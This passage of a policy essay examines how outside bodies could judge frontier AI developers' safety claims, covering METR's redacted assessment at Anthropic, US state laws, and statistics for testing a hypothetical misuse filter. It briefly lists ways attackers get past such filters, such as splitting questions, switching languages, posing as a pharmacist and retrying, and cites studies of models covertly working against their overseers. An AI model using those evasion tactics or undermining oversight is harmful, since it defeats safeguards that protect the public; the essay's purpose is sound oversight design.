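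People who think a clause of the Code breaks the Act have struggled to get it reviewed. The Act requires developers to document how much energy their models use, but the Code excuses them when data are missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that this exemption contradicts the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission maintained that it could judge the Code only as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Ombudswoman Anjinho closed her inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*).

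### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given outsiders more access than the law requires. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR staff were getting access like that of employees. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that information and give the public their conclusions. In an agreement with the White House, companies had also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

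The depth of an evaluator's access matters. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

The assessment METR published on 5 November 2026 went much deeper. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find a model's faults before the next one arrives. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.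 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included figures on training compute, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

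When a company withholds a method for faster progress on safety grounds, its reason is harder to assess than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy. If the method spreads, every developer speeds up, and people worried about safety should want to avoid that. But a company that only wanted to keep its lead would give the same reason.

Readers of the published version can check the part based on benchmark scores. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The public evidence alone therefore leaves much room for doubt, and METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR kept the right to say whether redactions affected its findings. It also published a table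 of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow that progress.

Another reason to trust METR is that it has contradicted Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size and its questions, among other things. The November work found a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated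 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests the review had some influence. But Anthropic said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, and its private report had already put it close to the threshold.

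METR is still in a weaker position than the FSC's accreditor, because certifiers cannot avoid the accreditor. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

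The independence of other evaluators is also an open question. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. One of its evaluators is Accenture, whose Italian subsidiary helped run the drafting of the EU Code. Accenture also sells AI services, so even if it owns no shares in Anthropic, it is unclear whether it should judge one of the main suppliers of AI.

Heavy redaction can sometimes be avoided. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. That study covered how models behave, while the November study covered how Anthropic trains them, which is information competitors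 would value more. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Elected representatives could then read the evidence even if nobody published it.

### What American law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Any member of the public can report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers may black out parts of what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

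New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Both laws let the public read a developer's promises, and a campaign group could compare them with the company's conduct and alert the authorities. Neither law gives the group a right to see the tests behind a claim or a role in deciding whether to believe it.

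Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could expose a gap like the one METR found between the public and private versions of a report, but the Gujarat trial suggests that this will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them.

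| Proposal | Main difference | What an outsider would gain |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | A regulator to complain to |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | A decision to argue over before people use the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

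Transformer's account of the three doesn't mention a seat for consumer or civil society groups in any of them. Liability would probably give outsiders the most power, because a person harmed by a model could take the developer to court without first persuading a committee, though only after the harm had happened. A federal regulator would presumably have to consider public comments on its rules, which would expose it to the information capture that Wagner described.

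### How the setting differs from the five bodies

Only a handful of companies build frontier models. A public member can keep up with five developers more easily than choose among 129 IETF working groups. But having so few companies also makes it harder to benefit from disagreements within industry and to pool data without exposing company secrets. At Codex, health groups did best when dairy producers disagreed with other manufacturers, whereas Google and Microsoft used the same sentence about discrimination even though they compete in AI. The formula makers' association could pool its members' data on nutrient levels, but if four AI developers published an average, each could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the other three.

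Secrecy also makes AI models harder to investigate than timber. People can test a released model within the limits its developer sets, but companies often use their strongest models only internally. Earthsight traced Samise's timber through transport records, satellite images and court files, without the company's help. An unreleased model leaves far fewer traces, so an investigator's best source may be an employee. This makes SB 53's whistleblower protections more important than they look.

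Publishing the details of safety tests can also be dangerous. A full account of how testers got a chatbot to help with a pathogen could show an attacker what to type. If JECFA had published the full ractopamine trial, the drug's manufacturer might have suffered, but nobody could have used the results as a weapon. AI developers therefore have a better reason for secrecy than food companies do. This also makes it easier for them to hide commercial information, because readers cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph would have helped a terrorist or a competitor.

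Standards procedures can also be slow compared with AI development. JECFA set its acceptable intake for ractopamine in 2004, and Codex adopted the limits in 2012. METR estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of task AI can handle now doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and the estimate covers tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The table applies this doubling rate to the time several procedures take.

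| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's work inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6 times |
| Holding up a W3C draft with a formal objection | 6 months | 3 times |
| Drafting the EU Code | 10 months | 7 times |
| Interval between annual audits | 12 months | 10 times |
| Signing of the Illinois law to its first audits | About 18 months | 32 times |
| Ractopamine at Codex | 8 years | Over 100 million times |

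The last figure is not a forecast, since a trend of this kind is unlikely to last eight years. Progress was slower while the EU was drafting its Code, so the 7 is too high for that period. Task length does not measure danger, because a developer can improve a model's safeguards along with its abilities.

Ractopamine did not change between 2004 and 2012, so the argument about six volunteers was as relevant at the end of the wait as at the beginning. But a judgement about an AI model can become outdated within months. METR published its summary on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by November Anthropic was assessing Mythos 5.2. An objection that takes six months to resolve may be about a model that the developer has already replaced, although an objection to the testing method would still apply to the next one.

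Standards bodies can move quickly when they have to. ICANN's board did so with its emergency rules on the public directory of domain owners, though the permanent rules took another seven years.

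## Setting up a body to judge an AI safety claim

Suppose a developer claims that "our misuse filter blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests". The filter is a program that reads what people ask a chatbot and stops requests for help with, say, making a nerve agent. As evidence, the developer reports a test in which the filter blocked 97 out of 100 requests. This hypothetical claim is about as simple as a safety claim can be, so a body that could not judge it could not judge harder ones either.

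### The question

The body could ask whether a model is safe, or only whether the evidence supports one stated claim about it. The FSC uses its label to answer a broad question, and Greenpeace complained that the label meant different things in different countries. Codex answered a narrow question when it set limits for ractopamine, so EFSA could show exactly where the evidence was weak.

A body with few staff is probably better off with the narrow question. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, takes this approach in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which calls for outside evaluators with employee-like access to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report publicly. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The developer in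 our example makes a claim about dangerous requests in general but tested only 100 of them.

The drawback is that developers choose what to claim. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that current American proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and leave out more common harms, such as those from a model that screens job applicants. Public members could therefore have the right to ask developers for further claims. For example, they might ask how often the filter turns away ordinary chemistry students, and a developer unwilling to answer would have to refuse in public.

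### What 97 out of 100 shows

A filter that blocked 95 per cent of dangerous requests would do this well by luck in about one test in four. Statisticians therefore look for the lowest true rate at which a result this good would turn up at least one time in twenty. Here that rate is 92.4 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the test supports a claim of about 92 per cent, which is less than the developer claimed.

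To support a claim of 95 per cent, the developer needs a test that a filter blocking exactly 95 per cent of requests would pass no more than one time in twenty. If nothing gets through, 59 requests are enough, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is 0.0485. If three get through, the developer needs 153.

These minimum sizes are hard on good filters. The table shows how often a filter that really blocks 97 per cent would pass.

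| Test requests | Most failures that still support 95% | Chance that a 97% filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% |
| 153 | 3 | 32% |
| 500 | 16 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% |

The body should also fix the number of requests in advance. Otherwise a developer could plan for 59, see one failure, and extend the test to 93 requests, where one failure is allowed, then to 124, where two are, and to 153, where three are. A filter that blocks exactly 95 per cent of requests would pass at one of those points about 11 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. The requests also have to differ, because ten rewordings of the same request are closer to one test than to ten.

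Sample size is a much bigger problem when the harm is rare. To support a claim that fewer than one dangerous request in 100,000 gets through, the developer would need about 300,000 requests with no failures. Kaur (2026) compared eight published sets of test requests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging tests for the rarest harms and provide other kinds of evidence instead.

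### What the arithmetic leaves open

The arithmetic treats the 100 requests as a fair sample of what attackers will ask. If the people who built the filter also wrote the test, the requests probably resemble the examples they trained it on. An outside evaluator can write new requests, but has to hide them from the developer, who could otherwise tune the filter to them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators therefore need secrecy, just as developers do.

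Real attackers may also behave differently from testers. They can split a question into harmless-looking parts, switch languages or pose as a pharmacist. They can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from refusals and a developer may close the account.

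Whether 95 per cent is good enough depends on how much harm the other 5 per cent can do. Developers can address this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) converts a company's verbal risk levels into a numerical limit on expected large-scale harm, then argues that the safeguards keep the risk below it. Our filter's blocking rate would be one number in such an argument, and a public member could ask where each of the others came from.

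A neatly structured safety case can make guesses look firmer than they are. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on established safety engineering to criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have written so far, and argues for more attention to risk throughout a system's life. Engineering cannot determine T, because choosing it means deciding how much harm people should have to accept.

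| Question about the filter | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Does 97 out of 100 support 95%? | Technical members |
| Were the requests different enough from each other? | Technical members |
| Who should write the requests? | Public members |
| Do the requests resemble real attacks? | Both, with people who deal with abuse |
| How confident should the body be? | Public members |
| Is 95% good enough? | Public members |
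| How many harmless requests may the filter refuse? | Public members, once technical members have measured it |

### Members

Developers could have a bloc of votes, as companies do in the FSC, or appear only as witnesses, as drug makers in effect do before JECFA. The FSC's blocs kept timber companies and campaigners in one scheme, but they also let industry block a tracking rule that had wide support. When a body judges a claim rather than writes a rule, the developer is a party to the case, so making it a witness would suit this setting better. But a developer without a vote may cooperate less, and the body would lose the votes of the people who know the filter best.

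A workable panel might have five public members and four technical ones, none of them paid by a developer. The technical members would be hard to find. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman finds that many of the twelve evaluation organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share funders, staff and board members with one another or with the AI industry. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology that evaluators and developers' staff could form an ideological "monoculture". Agreement among four such experts would be little stronger evidence than the opinion of one, for the reason Goldman gave.

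A commenter on the post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* defends the movement of staff between industry and its overseers, arguing that expertise is rare and that it is fairer to criticise an evaluator's particular decisions than its connections. That is reasonable where outsiders can see the decisions, but much of an evaluator's work on a frontier model is secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes waiting periods for people moving between companies and audit roles in either direction. Several of its co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so the proposal would limit their own careers.

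### Money

The developer could hire the evaluator, or developers could pay into a fund that assigns one. The FSC uses the first approach, which costs little to run but gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors became far more accurate under a central fund with random assignment and rechecks. Kalkar and colleagues also point to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to a rival if they disliked the rating.

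One proposal is to charge a compulsory fee and appoint a fund administrator that neither developers nor evaluators help to govern. A voluntary trust would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into one for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

The cost is small for large AI developers. Five public members at the lower IETF figure of about $130,000 a year and three engineers at ICANN's average of $228,500 would cost about $1.34 million a year. Engineers who can test frontier models may cost three times as much, which would bring the total to about $2.7 million. If five developers split that equally, each would pay roughly 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which New York's law starts to apply. The political difficulty is greater, since only a legislature can make every developer pay.

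AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the main American proposals developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. An insurer would want to know whether the filter blocks 95 per cent. But it cares only about losses it would have to pay, and victims of a poisoning may never find out which chatbot the attacker used. Insurance could supplement the fund, but it would give public members no say over what counts as good enough.

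### Evidence and secrecy

The body could accept what the developer sends or have the power to demand more. JECFA manages without that power because drug makers want its approval, but EFSA needed the company's full file on ractopamine to find the flaws in it. To judge our filter, the body would need a list of every test the developer ran. Suppose the filter's true block rate is exactly 95 per cent, and the developer tests it on three separate sets of 100 requests and reports only the best result. The developer would have a 59 per cent chance of reporting a block rate of 97 per cent or better.

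Developers don't always provide what evaluators need. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. They add that the EU Code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write down beforehand what it needs and why. A developer that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the evidence still did not arrive, the evaluator could report that there was not enough to judge the claim, so a developer could not pass by withholding it. The process would require an arbitrator, secure rooms and some weeks of argument.

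Even full access has limits. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

Public members need some way to use evidence that the public cannot see. Three arrangements could help.

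| Arrangement | What the public side gains | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public members with security clearance | Someone with a public mandate sees the evidence | They cannot explain it to the groups they speak for, and whoever grants clearance can exclude critics |
| Published summaries that list every refusal | Anyone can see what is missing and the reason given | Nobody outside can tell whether the reason is good |
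| An evaluator who answers to the public members | A specialist checks the numbers on their instructions | It is the most expensive, and public members must trust its judgement |

The arrangements work best together. Two cleared members could tell the rest whether a refusal seemed justified without repeating the secret, and the evaluator could run the tests that neither member has the skill to run. In a recent precedent for recorded refusals, Apollo Research placed six people inside OpenAI in November 2026 for a four-month study of whether models try to undermine their overseers. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

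An evaluator's independence also depends on what work they hope to get next. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard on conflicts of interest requires some disclosures and recusals. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it cannot address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. A fund that assigns evaluators mostly removes this last problem, because the developer no longer sends the invitations.

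### Reaching a decision

Suppose the public side's evaluator writes 500 new requests and 14 get through the filter. That is fewer than the 16 in the table, so the test supports the claim. But 100 of the requests were in languages other than English, and 12 of the 14 failures were among them. The filter blocked only 88 per cent of requests in those languages, and an attacker can choose to write in one of them.

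A body that decided by vote might note that the average was above 95 per cent and move on without answering the objection about languages, as governments at Codex did over ractopamine. Under the IETF's rule of rough consensus, the objection would stay open until someone answered it. That rule takes time, and talks can run long when nobody has to finish, as they did in the Do Not Track group.

The body could use both by publishing an answer to each objection by a fixed date and then voting. Approval would need a majority of the five public members as well as of the whole panel. That copies the FSC's chamber test without giving industry a chamber. Members should agree before the test what result would count, including whether each language has to reach 95 per cent. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a method for approving AI systems that uses a similar sequence and never counts an unresolved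 claim as safe. Srivastava works alone and has tried the method only on an invented refund system.

If the vote fails, the claim could be accepted or rejected by default. At the W3C, where groups continue by default, the companies behind copy-protected video only had to wait. Rejecting the claim by default would give the developer a reason to seek agreement instead of waiting, but it would also let three stubborn public members hold up an honest company. Those members should at least have to publish what evidence would change their minds. Under this default, the body would announce that the claim lacks support, and a regulator with legal powers would decide whether the developer may still release the model.

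### Appeals, expiry and retests

Either side might appeal to a court or to a second panel of specialists. Courts can issue orders, but a case as long as Namecheap's against ICANN would outlast most frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues prefer that the fund pay for a panel of licensed evaluators who had no part in the first assessment. Such a panel could report within a month, though it might share the first evaluator's assumptions. Public groups should be able to appeal on the same terms as the developer, and anyone who thinks the body broke its own rules could still go to court.

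An approval could last for a fixed period, like a forest certificate, or end when something changes. A fixed period is easy to administer, but Samise kept its certificate after a government ban that its certifier had not heard about. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds. Srivastava would cancel only the evidence that a change affects, so a developer would not have to repeat everything after a small update.

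For the filter, three events should trigger a retest:

- The developer changes the filter, in which case the old blocking rate no longer describes it.
- The developer puts a more capable model behind the filter. The rate may stay the same, but the answers that get through could do more damage, so public members would have to reconsider whether 95 per cent is enough.
- Someone reports a new way of getting past the filter.

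A 90-day limit would cover changes that nobody reported. The body could also copy Gujarat and recheck a random fifth of approved claims without warning. The evaluator would have to write some new requests for each retest, because the developer can learn from the ones it has already seen.

### Delay

Opponents of such a body can point out that older standards bodies spent years on products that changed much more slowly. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Delaying a release also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a better model. And a developer might keep the model for internal use, which a check on public releases would not cover.

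Some of the delay is avoidable. The evaluator can write its requests before the model is ready, and the thousand-request test would probably take days. If the body had 30 days to decide and an appeal panel another 30, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.5 over those 60 days at METR's rate. The objection is stronger for claims about rare disasters, because that evidence takes longer to gather. The design above doesn't cover internal use, and Brundage and colleagues are right that audits should.

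### False assurance

A stamp of approval could make people trust a model more than the evidence justifies. Miranda Bogen and colleagues warn in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. They cite a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Lawmakers are under pressure to set up a system quickly. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits while legislators are still learning about the pitfalls.

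The most serious objection is that a company could present a limited finding as a general endorsement, and good statistics do not prevent this. "The filter blocked 97 per cent of 500 test requests, with weaker results outside English" could become "independently verified" on the company's website. The body can reduce the risk by refusing to issue a logo and by requiring any company that cites its finding to print the limits beside it. Mistakes are more harmful when approval brings legal benefits. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets verified companies use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, so someone harmed by a wrongly approved model could face that approval in court. Without the body, however, the public often has only the developer's own figure of 97 out of 100, which nobody is in a position to question.

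### Should the government decide alone?

An elected government can compel evidence and punish lies, and it already has people with security clearances. Voters can remove it, whereas nobody outside the body chose its five public members. Supporters of licensed private evaluators reply, as AI Frontiers summarises them, that officials know less about these systems than the developers do and that fixed rules cannot keep up. Under California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), the state will license evaluators, but according to Kalkar and colleagues no developer has to use one.

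The case for government authority is strongest in deciding what should follow from a finding. A private panel should not be able to ban a product, and Kalkar and colleagues agree that evaluators should not choose which risks need government action. The case is weaker for judging the evidence, because governments also buy AI models and want their own developers to succeed. The .org sale also showed how much can depend on one official's view.

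Government and the body can share the work. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit and oversee outside assessors. An official could still overrule a finding that the filter fails in other languages, but only after the finding was public.
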